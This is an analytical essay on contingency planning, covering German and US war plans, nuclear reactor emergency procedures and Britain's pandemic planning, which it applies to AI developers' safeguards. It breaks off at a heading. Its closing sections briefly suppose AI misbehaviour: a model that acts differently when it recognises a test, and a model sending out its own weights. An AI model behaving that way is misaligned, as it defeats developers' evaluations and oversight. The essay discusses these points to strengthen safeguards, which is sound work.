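Historians disagree about whose plan Moltke was following. In the traditional account, his predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, left a plan for a huge sweep through Belgium and around Paris, and Moltke weakened it. Zuber argues in *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan* that this was never Germany's war plan. He describes the document as a rough draft that Schlieffen never tested in a war game, and says that by 1914 Schlieffen's daughters were keeping it with the family photographs. To get around Paris, the army would also have needed 24 divisions that it did not have in 1906. Zuber thinks Schlieffen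 meant to wait for the French and Russians to attack, and then counterattack.

Several specialists have rejected Zuber's argument, one of them in the article "There Was a Schlieffen Plan". Annika Mombauer, another critic, accepts that Zuber made people re-examine old assumptions. But she thinks the debate changes little of what is known about the origins of the war, according to Connecticut in World War I's *The Schlieffen Plan, part 3*. The debate began in 1999 and was still going on when Vlasov reviewed it in *"Schlieffen Plan" Debate*.

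The dispute affects who should be blamed for Germany's defeat on the Marne, but it hardly affects the lesson of 1 August. On either account, the army had only one deployment ready, in the west. The staff had reasonably tailored its preparations to the most likely war, but this was dangerous because preparing for any other war took a year.

### From colour plans to Rainbow

Between the world wars, American planners gave each possible opponent a colour, such as Orange for Japan and Red for Britain. Morton's *Germany First*, an official history of how the Allies settled their strategy, reports that the planners gave Orange most of their attention. They finished the first postwar Orange plan in 1924 and had revised it at least half a dozen times by 1938. Each revision required changes to the separate Army and Navy plans and to those for the Philippines, Hawaii, Panama and other posts. The planners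 also considered the possibility of a surprise Japanese air attack on Pearl Harbor.

The United States never fought the war that the Orange planners had assumed, in which it would fight Japan alone, in the Pacific, with no allies on either side. Morton considers this a reasonable estimate of the most probable threat at the time, and most officials shared it. But by late 1937, Germany, Italy and Japan had joined in a pact, and the Joint Board, the committee of senior officers that oversaw such planning, called the existing plan "unsound in general".

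Planning for a much less likely war, against Britain and Japan together, proved more useful. An Army draft of 1923 called that coalition unlikely, and the services never adopted a joint plan for it. But the planners had to decide how to use a fleet too small to attack in two oceans. They recommended seeking a decisive result in the Atlantic and staying on the defensive in the Pacific. The United States followed roughly that strategy against Germany and Japan after 1941.

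The services' first attempt to make Orange more flexible was less impressive. The Army wanted a purely defensive position in the Pacific, and the Navy wanted to attack Japan. Under the compromise of February 1938, US forces would first take up a position of readiness, from which they could attack Japan or respond to a threat in the Atlantic. Morton calls this an enormous advance. Matloff and Snell (1953) say in *The War Plans*, another official history, that the planners reached agreement by avoiding the disputed issues. The Navy removed references to an offensive war, the Army gave up a clause requiring the President's permission for operations west of Midway, and nobody specified how long the advance across the Pacific should take. A plan may seem to suit many futures only because the planners have left out the difficult decisions.

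In June 1939, the Joint Board ordered five new plans, named Rainbow to distinguish them from the earlier plans named after single colours. The United States would face a coalition in all five.

| Plan | Major allies | Main effort |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow 1 | None | Defend the Americas as far south as the bulge of Brazil |
| Rainbow 2 | Britain and France | Attack across the Pacific, with a limited part in Europe |
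| Rainbow 3 | None | Defend the same area as in Rainbow 1, then move early into the western Pacific |
| Rainbow 4 | None | Defend all of North and South America |
| Rainbow 5 | Britain and France | Send forces to Europe or Africa to defeat Germany and Italy, and stay on the defensive in the Pacific |

Rainbow 1 was the common core, because US forces had to meet its conditions before they could carry out any of the other plans. The Joint Board also ranked the five plans, so the staff did not have to finish them all at once.

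The ranking changed with events. After war began in Europe that September, Rainbow 2 seemed the best fit, and the Army had written four drafts of it by April 1940. When Germany then attacked in the west, the planners turned to Rainbow 4, which had been given the lowest priority a month earlier, and finished it by the end of May.

The planners also gave it a trigger, concluding that the loss of either the British or the French fleet would automatically set the date of mobilisation. If Germany and Italy acquired both fleets, they could begin operations in the Americas within six months, and US forces needed six months to mobilise. Any time spent arguing about whether to mobilise would therefore have left the forces unready.

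### Planning on the worst case

In June 1940, the American military staff wanted to plan for the worst case, in which Britain left the war and the French fleet went to the enemy. The chief of the Army's War Plans Division therefore recommended that the United States commit no more material aid to the Allies, because American forces would need the weapons themselves. President Franklin Roosevelt, however, expected Britain to keep fighting. He argued that a small amount of aid was worth giving if it would enable the British to hold out and would not seriously delay American preparations.

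Britain kept fighting. Nobody knows whether it would have done so without American help, but the staff's proposal would have made the worst case somewhat more likely. The minimax rules for choosing a safeguard take the possible paths as given, so they cannot reveal this kind of mistake. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it assumed that a leap in capability was imminent and took staff away from testing to race ahead of its rivals.

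In November 1940, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, compared four courses of action. He recommended a strong offensive in the Atlantic as Britain's ally while staying on the defensive in the Pacific. He also wanted at least the "skeleton" of alternative plans in case the situation changed. British and American officers agreed on a similar strategy in early 1941, and US planners built a new version of the Rainbow 5 war plan around it, finishing it on 30 April.

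In January 1941, Roosevelt put the chance that Germany and Japan would act simultaneously against the United States at one in five. He later read the Rainbow 5 war plan but withheld his approval. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, reasoned that since the President had not disapproved it, the Army could go ahead with detailed preparations. The services put the plan into effect when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, and Germany declared war a few days later.

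None of the five original plans turned out to be quite right. In the 1939 version of Rainbow 5, France was an ally, and France's defeat made the staff's work of May 1940 obsolete within a month. The 1941 version set out objectives and missions but left operations for later. Its most lasting element was the decision to put the Atlantic first, which the Allies kept to throughout the war even though the United States entered it after an attack in the Pacific. To put the Atlantic first, the planners had to accept the probable loss of the Philippines, Guam and Wake Island.

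The value of the earlier work is also disputed. American Diplomacy's *Rainbow War Plans That Worked* (2005), a book review, notes that the Army's official historians often criticised prewar planning as largely irrelevant. The book it reviews argues that students at the Army War College had anticipated most of the war's major strategic questions. The long effort on Orange supports the historians' criticism, but the two-ocean studies support the book. Those studies were useful even though the planners chose the wrong enemies, because the problem of dividing a fleet was the same.

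### One plan for every nuclear war

The first comprehensive US plan for nuclear war shows that combining plans into one does not make the result robust. By the late 1950s, several American commands had their own nuclear weapons and often aimed them at the same targets. In 1960, a joint staff combined the commands' plans into the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62), which took effect in April 1961.

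President John F. Kennedy received a briefing on SIOP-62, the US plan for nuclear war, in September 1961. The text of the briefing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), describes 14 options, which differed in how long the forces had to prepare.

| Option | Preparation time | Aircraft and missiles ready to launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, with perhaps 15 minutes' warning | 1,004 |
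| 7 | 6 hours | 1,658 |
| 14 | 14 hours or more | 2,244 |

All the options drew on one list of targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. With full preparation, US forces would deliver 3,267 weapons against 1,060 aiming points. The Joint Chiefs said a president could hold back strikes on the smaller communist states, except against their air defences, and could even order forces not to attack cities directly. But they warned that doing so carried grave risks, because the plan was "designed for execution as a whole". Later bombers relied on earlier strikes to clear a path through the defences, and nobody could quickly rework the plan once the order had gone out.

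The Joint Chiefs designed the plan this way because an all-out Soviet attack would destroy much of the command system, so the response had to be simple enough for the survivors to carry out. They feared that too many options would cause confusion and make success less likely. They therefore prepared for great uncertainty about how much warning they would get and which bases would survive, but made far less allowance for uncertainty about who was fighting, or why.

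At a briefing on the US nuclear war plan, General David Shoup, who commanded the Marine Corps, asked what would happen to the Chinese targets if China was not in the war (Burr, 2004, *The Creation of SIOP-62*, a collection of declassified documents). General Thomas Power, who directed the planning, reportedly replied that he hoped nobody would think of that "because it would really screw up the plan". Shoup answered that a plan was not a good one if it killed millions of Chinese in a war that was not theirs. *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (Unredacted, 2011) also gives an estimate of 104 million Chinese dead.

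Demanding near-certainty made the plan even larger. For the most important targets, the staff apparently wanted a 90% chance of severe damage. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that requiring 70% instead would halve the forces needed, while requiring 99% would double them.

A simple model gives almost the same figures. If each weapon independently has a chance *q* of destroying a target, the chance that *n* weapons all fail is (1 − *q*)^*n*. A 90% requirement allows a failure chance of 0.1. A 99% requirement allows 0.01, which is 0.1 squared, so it takes twice as many weapons. A 70% requirement allows 0.3, so it takes about half as many as the 90% requirement.

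The planners' standards required three 80-kiloton weapons for a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had bombed with a single 22-kiloton weapon. Extra weapons made sense to an officer responsible for one target, but they increased the danger to everyone else. Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, warned that fallout from so many American weapons could endanger the country's own forces and friendly nations. President Dwight Eisenhower told an aide that the plan "[frightened] the devil out of me", but he had only weeks left in office and did not change it.

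Burr quotes the historian David Rosenberg, who called SIOP-62 both a technical triumph and "an American Schlieffen Plan". The staff had tailored it to one war, an all-out struggle with the whole communist bloc, and a president would have had little ready for any other nuclear war.

### The search for smaller options

Successive administrations took about 15 years to obtain limited alternatives to the plan. The plan appalled McNamara, but the first revision under him was still massively destructive, according to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007). One insider described the new options as "five choices for massive retaliation". Documents published by the National Security Archive (2005) show that in 1971 the smallest of the five still required about 3,200 weapons. By then, however, a president could exclude a whole country, such as China, from attack.

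Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, called the plan a "horror strategy". He worried that a president with no smaller option might be paralysed in a crisis. He began asking for alternatives in 1969, Nixon signed an order for them in January 1974, and a new plan took effect in early 1976.

Some objections to limited nuclear options were sound. A Pentagon study found that US command centres could carry out a prepared attack, but were not both survivable and capable enough to direct a limited nuclear war. General John Meyer, who headed Strategic Air Command, doubted that the Soviets would see an attack of more than a few missiles as limited. State Department planners feared that talk of controlled escalation would weaken deterrence and make leaders overconfident. Extra options help only if commanders can carry them out under pressure and the other side responds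 as they expect.

### Planning without a named enemy

In the 1990s, the Pentagon sized its forces mainly to fight two regional wars at about the same time, with Iraq and North Korea as the model opponents. Paul Davis, an analyst at RAND, objected to relying on a few standard scenarios. A force that won in the official version of a war might lose if it had less warning, allies refused it bases or the enemy used different tactics.

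His alternative was capabilities-based planning, which Mengesha and colleagues later tried out on AI crises. In a 2002 RAND report, Davis described it as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges and circumstances, within a budget that forces choices. An analyst takes a task such as stopping an armoured invasion and varies the warning, the terrain, the enemy's strength and the help from allies. The analyst then looks for an affordable mix of forces that can cope with many combinations of these conditions.

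The Quadrennial Defense Review of September 2001, a periodic statement of US defence policy, adopted the approach. It called for planners to focus more on how an enemy might fight than on who the enemy might be or where the war might happen. The text was largely complete before the attacks of 11 September, which seemed to support the approach because al-Qaeda was neither of the two model opponents.

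In threat-based planning, planners instead start with a named enemy's forces and work out what would defeat them. This can produce the wrong force if the enemy changes, but it shows how much is needed. For example, a navy that wants to be able to sink an invasion fleet might need 100 missiles against 50 poorly defended ships and 1,000 against 200 well-defended ones. Without a specific enemy in mind, it cannot tell which number is enough.

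Critics complained that capabilities-based planning set no priorities, because a service could defend almost any weapon by describing a future in which it would be useful. Davis's definition includes a budget for this reason, but a budget only forces a choice and gives no basis for deciding which futures matter most. The 2001 review used capabilities-based planning but also set the size of the force by the number of wars to be fought. Its requirements included defeating attacks in two regions at about the same time and winning decisively in one of them.

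Later strategies returned to named threats. The 2018 National Defense Strategy put competition with China and Russia first. The 2022 strategy called China the "pacing challenge", the rival against which the Pentagon would measure its forces, and called Russia an "acute threat". The January 2026 strategy ranks defending the US homeland first and deterring China second. In August 2025, the Pentagon ordered an end to the requirements system that had applied capabilities-based planning to weapons programmes since 2003.

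These changes do not show that the approach failed, because American officials had become more confident that China was the most important opponent, which made it more reasonable to prepare mainly for a war with China. But that war could be a blockade of Taiwan, an invasion or a missile attack on American bases. Each would require different forces, so Davis's method is still useful to a planner who already knows the enemy.

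### What carries over to AI safeguards

An AI company could easily face Moltke's difficulty. If tests showed that a new model was far more capable than expected, and stricter containment would take three months to build, the company would have to pause its work or continue with containment designed for a weaker model. It could shorten that delay by preparing part of the stricter system in advance, much as Stark wanted skeleton plans for other wars.

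SIOP-62 suggests a separate problem with having too few responses between doing nothing and doing everything. A company whose only prepared response is to shut down every model for every customer may hesitate when the warning is ambiguous. Smaller steps, such as cutting one model's internet access or restricting it to vetted users, are easier to order early. The Joint Chiefs' objection also applies here, because staff may lose time deciding which step to use if there are too many or if they have never practised them.

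AI developers also face a version of the navy's missile problem. The claim "We can contain a dangerous model" leaves out how capable a model the containment can hold. A developer has to specify the abilities that each safeguard must withstand, even if it doesn't predict when a leap in capability will come.

Other military lessons carry over less well because opponents respond to plans. On 29 July 1914, Moltke told the German chancellor that Austria had mobilised eight army corps against Serbia and that Russia was preparing to mobilise twelve (Moltke, 1914, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*). Each side's preparations gave the other a reason to go further. An AI developer's problem is easier than a general's in one respect, because preparing for gradual growth does not cause capability to jump. But thieves can study a company's security, users can look for ways around its restrictions, and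 a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Safeguards against these dangers may weaken as thieves, users or models learn how they work.

Major wars are also rare. Germany used its 1914 plan once, and the United States never carried out SIOP-62. An AI developer can test its safeguards on every new model and practise withdrawing a model several times a year. It can therefore learn much faster than a general staff about ordinary failures, such as a monitor that misses an obvious attack. It can learn less from drills about a model far more capable than any it has handled, just as Moltke could not learn from peacetime manoeuvres what would happen on the Marne.

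Even after a success, it is hard to tell how much the plan contributed. The Allies had far greater industrial resources than their enemies and might have won the Second World War with a worse plan than Rainbow 5. The absence of nuclear war since 1961 does not show that SIOP-62 deterred one, because Soviet leaders may never have intended to attack. Similarly, a developer that goes two years without a serious incident cannot be sure whether its safeguards worked or its models were not yet capable enough to test them.

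## What have nuclear operators and pandemic planners learned about general procedures?

Nuclear operators and public health officials have used their emergency plans in real accidents and outbreaks, and some of those plans failed because they suited a different kind of emergency. Both professions then moved towards general procedures, which let staff start protecting the most important things before anyone knows what has gone wrong.

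### Three Mile Island

Water cooled the reactor that failed at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and high pressure kept the water from boiling. The water had to cover the core even after shutdown, because nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat. No instrument measured the depth of water above the core, so operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank of water with a cushion of steam on top.

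At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stopped. The steam generators could no longer carry enough heat away from the reactor, so its cooling water grew hotter and the pressure rose.

1. A relief valve on the pressurizer opened to let out steam, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds.
2. Pressure fell again, but the valve stuck open and cooling water kept escaping through it.
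3. A light in the control room went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close.
4. Emergency pumps started automatically and injected more water. But as pressure kept falling, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water into the pressurizer. The level there rose while the reactor was losing water.
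5. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without the steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure. Within about five minutes, they cut the emergency injection sharply.
6. More than an hour later, the main pumps were shaking because they were moving a mixture of steam and water. The operators shut them off to protect them, and the water soon dropped below the top of the core.
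7. After about two hours and 20 minutes, the staff closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. About half the core eventually melted, though little radiation escaped.

The President's Commission on the accident found that mechanical faults started it and human errors made it much worse. The operators' main error was to turn down the pumps that were saving the reactor, which was sensible given what they believed about the valve and the water level.

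The written procedures did not correct that belief. US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff later reviewed the plant's 70 operating, abnormal and emergency procedures. These included separate emergency procedures for a pressurizer failure and for a loss of cooling water, so an operator had to identify the event before choosing the right one. A relief valve stuck open is both events at once. The procedure for a loss of cooling water listed falling pressure and a falling pressurizer level among the symptoms, but the crew saw the pressure fall and the level rise.

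The hot pipe beyond the valve was another clue, but the valve had been leaking for some time before the accident, so the staff were used to high temperature readings there. Once the crew had settled on the wrong explanation, they could fit most new evidence to it.

In September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio made the same mistake. A relief valve stuck open, and they cut the injection of cooling water when the pressurizer level rose. The reactor was not damaged because it had been running at low power and the crew found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Engineers at the company that built both plants' reactors pressed for new instructions, but none reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

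### Starting from symptoms

Within days of the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC told operators of similar reactors not to rely on the pressurizer level alone, and to keep the emergency pumps running until the cooling water was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point. An operator can check this from pressure and temperature without knowing whether there is a leak or where it is. Under that rule, the Three Mile Island crew would have left the pumps on.

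The larger reform took several years. In October 1980, the NRC collected its post-accident requirements in NUREG-0737. One item required the industry to reanalyse accidents, including those with several failures at once, and to rewrite emergency procedures accordingly. *Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737*, a later letter to the plants from the NRC's licensing director, Eisenhut, clarified what upgrading those procedures involved. The NRC wanted operators to be able to handle a broad range of accidents without first diagnosing the specific event. Its 1982 guidance, NUREG-0899, explained how to write such procedures.

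Engineers call them symptom-based procedures. They centre on a few critical safety functions, the things that must keep working if the fuel is to stay intact and radioactive material is to stay inside the plant. Westinghouse, a reactor maker, used six, in order of priority:

- stopping the chain reaction
- cooling the core
- carrying heat away from the reactor system
- keeping the reactor vessel and pipes intact
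- keeping the containment building intact
- keeping the right amount of water in the system

During an emergency, someone in the control room checks these functions repeatedly, in that order. If one is in serious danger, the crew stops what it is doing and restores that function, even if nobody knows why it is failing.

Reactor makers also kept event-specific procedures. Westinghouse's guidelines had one set of procedures for accidents that operators could recognise and another for restoring functions when the first set didn't fit or didn't work. Combustion Engineering, another manufacturer, surveyed existing procedures and interviewed operators before writing guidelines it called "event-function oriented".

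One reason for keeping both is that some accidents need opposite responses. If a relief valve sticks open, operators should keep injecting water. But if a tube bursts inside a steam generator, high pressure forces radioactive water from the reactor into the steam system, from which it can reach the outside air. The crew has to find the damaged generator, isolate it, lower the reactor's pressure and, once it is safe, stop injecting water. A crew that only protected the amount of water in the reactor would keep pumping, which would feed the leak and prolong the release.

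There is little evidence on how well symptom-based procedures work. In June 1985, Davis-Besse lost all water to its steam generators for about 12 minutes. The new procedures required the crew to cool the core directly by injecting water and letting it escape through the relief valve. The shift supervisor held off because he expected the normal pumps to restart soon, and direct cooling would have spilled radioactive water inside the containment building. The pumps did restart in time. During the same event, the relief valve failed to close properly, as it had in 1977, and an operator promptly shut the backup valve. The crew therefore handled a familiar fault quickly but hesitated to use the general remedy that the procedures required.

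In a 1994 study for the NRC, Emilie Roth, Randall Mumaw and Peter Lewis examined how crews from two plants used the new procedures in 38 simulated emergencies. Some crews worked out for themselves what was happening, which got them through situations that the procedures did not fully cover. General procedures made an early diagnosis less important, but operators still benefited from understanding the plant.

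The procedures also depended on calculations of how a damaged reactor behaves. The NRC had made only a limited number of its own calculations when it first assessed its plan to check the manufacturers' calculations. Even when operators don't need to identify the accident, they rely on engineers to have correctly predicted what adding water will do in a whole family of accidents.

No American power reactor has had a meltdown since 1979. But plants also gained better instruments, full-scale simulators, longer training and a shared system for reporting faults, so nobody can say how much the procedures contributed.

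### Backup that doesn't depend on the cause

Symptom-based procedures assume that some equipment still works. Almost none did at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan on 11 March 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and its backup diesel generators started as planned. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and the switchgear that distributed their power. Operators lost cooling and most of their instruments, and the cores of three reactors melted.

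This was a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. The plant had more than a dozen backup generators, but the same wave could reach most of them. One air-cooled generator on higher ground survived and kept two other reactors safe.

In March 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for almost any extreme external event that cut off their power and normal cooling, rather than for tsunamis alone. Plants had to be able to keep cooling the core and the pools that hold used fuel, and to keep the containment building functioning. Crews would begin with installed equipment, then connect portable pumps and generators kept on site, then receive more from elsewhere. The industry set up depots in Memphis and Phoenix to supply any plant in the country within 24 hours. Plants also fitted standard connections so that one site's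 pump would work at another.

The portable equipment helps only in accidents that leave time to use it. A pump that takes several hours to move and connect can help in a long power cut, but not when a large pipe break drains the reactor in minutes. Operators must also store the equipment where a disaster won't reach it, so they still have to decide which disasters to expect. In 2019, the NRC's commissioners voted three to two to write the arrangements into permanent rules, but dropped a proposal that the equipment should withstand newly recalculated floods and earthquakes as well as those in each plant's original design. Equipment that works whatever caused the power loss may therefore still depend on an old flood forecast.

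### Britain's influenza plan

In *Module 1 report*, the first report of Britain's public inquiry into the COVID-19 pandemic, Hallett (2024) concluded that the country had been ill prepared and had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". In 2019, many experts had thought Britain was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic, and an international index published that October ranked it second, after the United States.

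British officials planned for each major danger using a reasonable worst case, a single scenario meant to be severe but plausible. For infectious disease, they used two scenarios. The figures below come from the government's 2019 risk assessment.

| Scenario | Deaths in the UK | Assumption about controlling it |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic | 820,000 | No allowance for any measures taken in response |
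| Other new infectious disease | 200 | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |

COVID-19 fell in the wide gap between the two scenarios. By June 2023, it had contributed to more than 225,000 British deaths. Officials had based the second scenario on severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Their scientific advisers had said that another outbreak of a new disease was likely, but warned that they couldn't estimate its likelihood or impact more precisely. Hallett thinks the health department made a significant error in using SARS as the model for everything except influenza.

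The only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It was for influenza, but its planners believed that others could adapt it, an idea that officials summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The planners assumed that half the population might fall ill and that 2.5% of those people might die, which would mean about 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. They also assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so the plan was mostly about coping with illness and death, including up to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks.

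Officials had contact tracing for a small outbreak and hospital and mortuary plans for a huge one, but nothing in between. Nobody had worked out how to test, trace and isolate people on a national scale, because officials assumed that an outbreak would be either small enough for existing teams or unstoppable. They had also given little thought to lockdowns or their side effects. A government board later noted that lockdown was part of the reason the economy shrank by a quarter between February and April 2020. Staying at home is a very general measure because it slows almost any disease that spreads between people, but it is expensive to try for the first time in an emergency.

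Mengesha and colleagues attribute the failure to asymptomatic transmission (spread by people who feel well), which they say the influenza preparations did not anticipate. That can't be the whole explanation, because infection without symptoms was also widespread in influenza pandemics, according to a table of past outbreaks that Hallett reproduces. It was not widespread in SARS, so asymptomatic transmission undermined the small-outbreak scenario more, since that scenario assumed that tracing people with symptoms would be enough.

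Matt Hancock, health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that planning for influenza was a smaller mistake than the "flawed doctrine" of dealing with a disaster instead of preventing it. His argument is persuasive, though he had been responsible for that doctrine for 18 months. A severe influenza pandemic in 2020 would have matched the planners' scenario and could still have killed hundreds of thousands of people. Adding scenarios would not have helped much if planners had assumed in each that nothing could be done.

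### Was the scenario really the problem?

Some people think that the choice of scenario mattered less than a lack of money, staff and follow-through. The inquiry's own report contains a good deal of evidence for this. Hallett found that health and social care had been running close to or beyond capacity in normal times, and that high levels of heart disease, diabetes and obesity made the population more vulnerable. In Northern Ireland, the health department warned in its risk register that it might be unable to respond to an emergency. It then did too little, and the inquiry heard that it lacked the resources.

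Several documents also appear to have been falsely reassuring. Between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in national risk assessments that a contingency plan for SARS existed. When the inquiry asked for the plan, it received only internal documents from public health agencies, and Hallett is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed. In Scotland, officials largely reused the British risk assessment and substituted Scottish population figures.

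Exercises had also revealed the gap. In 2016, health officials rehearsed an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome, another coronavirus, and recommended work on contact tracing and quarantine. The exercise covered roughly the right scenario four years early, but it changed little. Duncan Robertson, in a commentary on the inquiry's report, complained that officials published lessons from such simulations but did not carry them out. He feared that the inquiry's recommendations would not be carried out either.

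Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended using few scenarios. She told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff didn't have the capacity to work through several kinds of pandemic. She argued that it was better to identify the capabilities the country needed and adapt them quickly. Two of the inquiry's experts agreed that it would be unreasonable to expect full preparation for a pandemic of that size from an unknown pathogen.

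The effects of resources and scenarios are hard to separate because officials use scenarios to argue for resources. A department that expects 200 deaths from a new disease will not get money for millions of tests. But South Korea is some evidence that the scenario matters. It had a serious outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome in 2015, changed its laws and laboratories as a result, and was testing and tracing widely within weeks of its first COVID-19 cases. It had prepared for a coronavirus, but it had also funded and practised those preparations, so its experience can't show which of these explains its quick response.

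Several senior advisers reached a conclusion similar to the nuclear industry's. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, wanted "the building blocks of lots of different capabilities". Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, said it was impossible to keep a specific response ready for every eventuality, but that generic abilities mattered across all of them. A stockpile of influenza drugs is useful only against influenza, while laboratories that can develop a test for a new virus and produce it in large quantities are also useful against a coronavirus or something unknown.

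### What Britain has changed

Hallett recommended that officials assess a range of scenarios for each kind of risk instead of relying on single worst cases. She said they should look at prevention as well as consequences, study how one emergency can set off another, and take account of what the country can do. She also accepted the Royal Academy of Engineering's advice that likelihood should not be the main basis for setting priorities, since nobody can estimate it with confidence for every risk.

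The UK Government conceded in July 2025 that it had not been as prepared as it should have been. Its central framework for managing emergencies is now "risk agnostic", meaning it applies whatever the cause. The government uses this framework as the basis for separate operational plans for each catastrophic risk. This resembles the nuclear arrangement, in which specific procedures build on a general one.

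Progress on scenarios has been slower. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on the 2025 plan, the pandemic scenario was once based on influenza alone and now covers all five routes of transmission. But officials still write a reasonable worst case for each risk. A review of the method is considering multiple scenarios, and any changes will take effect from 2027, three years after the inquiry recommended them.

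The 2026 National Capabilities Assessment is the government's internal check on whether it could cope with emergencies. It covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged the results. The Cabinet Office reports that it is acting on systemic findings but does not say what they were. Officials measured preparedness against the reasonable worst-case scenarios, so they could have found weaknesses in the response to those scenarios but were less likely to notice that a different kind of emergency would need a capability outside the 23.

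In autumn 2025, the government held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history. It used the early findings in a new pandemic strategy, published in March 2026, and planned a full report for the following winter.

In two other areas, the government has done less than the inquiry asked. Hallett wanted to abolish the system in which one department leads on each emergency, at least for emergencies that affect the whole country. The government has kept that system but given the Cabinet Office a stronger role in such emergencies. Hallett also wanted an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness. Ministers chose panels of outside experts instead, which a minister's written answer to Parliament describes as the response to that recommendation (Jarvis, 2026, *UK Resilience Academy*). A panel can criticise a plan, but it has less protection than a statutory body if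 a minister would rather not hear from it.

### All hazards and fifteen scenarios

Emergency planners have long used a broader version of the same idea, called all-hazards planning. A flood, a chemical leak and a bomb can all force people out of their homes, injure them and cut off their power. Planners therefore prepare once for shared tasks such as warning, evacuation, shelter, medical care and communication. They then add shorter plans for the needs specific to each hazard, such as decontamination after a chemical leak.

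Planners still have to decide which tasks to prepare for, usually by choosing some scenarios. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush ordered a national system of preparedness for all hazards. The Department of Homeland Security then developed 15 National Planning Scenarios and released them in July 2005, according to the Heritage Foundation's *National Disaster Planning Slowed by Inadequate Interagency Process*. Twelve concerned terrorism, and the other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane.

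Mengesha and colleagues argue that this mix of scenarios skewed the resulting list of response capabilities. To see how, suppose intelligence work to identify attackers would help in ten of the 12 terrorism scenarios and none of the other three, while mass evacuation would help in five of the terrorism scenarios and all three of the others.

| Response capability | Share of all 15 scenarios in which it helps | Share if terrorism and other disasters count equally |
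|---|---|---|
| Identifying attackers | 67% | 42% |
| Mass evacuation | 53% | 71% |

Intelligence work ranks first only because the planners wrote four times as many scenarios about terrorism. They may have had good reasons, since terrorism takes many forms and was officials' main concern in 2005. Giving the two groups equal weight is also a judgement, but one that everyone can see.

The harm done by the imbalance depends on how much the tasks overlap. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, concluded in 2005 that most response capabilities apply to every kind of emergency, and that preventing terrorist attacks is the part that needs unique ones. A hospital that prepares for many casualties from a bomb is also better prepared for an earthquake. But federal funding for local emergency services emphasised terrorism, although the services could use it for all hazards. Spending on shared tasks also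 helped a coastal city prepare for a storm, but spending on preventing attacks did not.

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005, a month after the release of the scenarios, and killed more than a thousand people. The 15 scenarios included a major hurricane but, as in Britain, listing the right scenario was not enough to prepare anyone for it. After the storm, GAO called for an all-hazards approach to risk to guide which abilities the country built, and also for robust training and realistic exercises to test them.

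### When a general procedure helps

General procedures worked best when people had little time or poor information, and when many causes threatened the same few things. Both were true at Three Mile Island, where the crew misread the reactor's condition for more than two hours. The first step for most of the faults they might have been facing was to keep the core covered with water.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on diagnosis. Suppose a specific procedure succeeds 95% of the time if operators have identified the cause correctly, and 30% of the time if they haven't. A general procedure succeeds 85% of the time whatever the cause. If *d* is the chance of a correct diagnosis, the specific procedure succeeds with probability:

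0.95*d* + 0.30(1 − *d*) = 0.30 + 0.65*d*

This exceeds 85% only if *d* is above about 85%. If every ten minutes spent on diagnosis lowers the specific procedure's chance of success by five percentage points, then after 20 minutes even a perfect diagnosis does no better than starting the general procedure immediately.

Now suppose there are two equally likely causes that need opposite responses, like the stuck valve and the burst tube. The general procedure succeeds 85% of the time against one and 35% against the other, an average of 60%. The specific procedures are better whenever the chance of a correct diagnosis is above about 46%, so even operators who tossed a coin would do slightly better with them. It usually makes sense to work on telling the two causes apart.

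In an emergency, nuclear operators can follow a general procedure to protect the core while they investigate, then switch to a specific one once they know what has happened. This works as long as the general procedure does little damage in the meantime.

AI developers will face some emergencies in which they can act before they know the cause and others in which they can't. If the computers running a model start sending large files to an unknown address, the cause might be a thief, a software fault or the model itself. Cutting the connection protects the weights in all three cases, and the developer can find the cause afterwards. But suppose hospitals are under cyberattack and are using the same model to find and repair the flaws that the attackers exploit. The developer should withdraw the model if it is helping the attackers, but withdrawing it would make the attack worse if it is mainly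 helping the defenders, so the developer has to find out which it is doing before acting.

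## Which AI developers' safeguards depend on gradual growth?

Much of what AI developers have written into their safety policies assumes that successive models will be similar enough for developers to learn about the next one from the current one. Cutting a suspicious connection doesn't depend on this assumption, because it protects a model's weights however capable the model is. Google DeepMind is unusual in having openly stated and defended the assumption.

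### What approximate continuity permits

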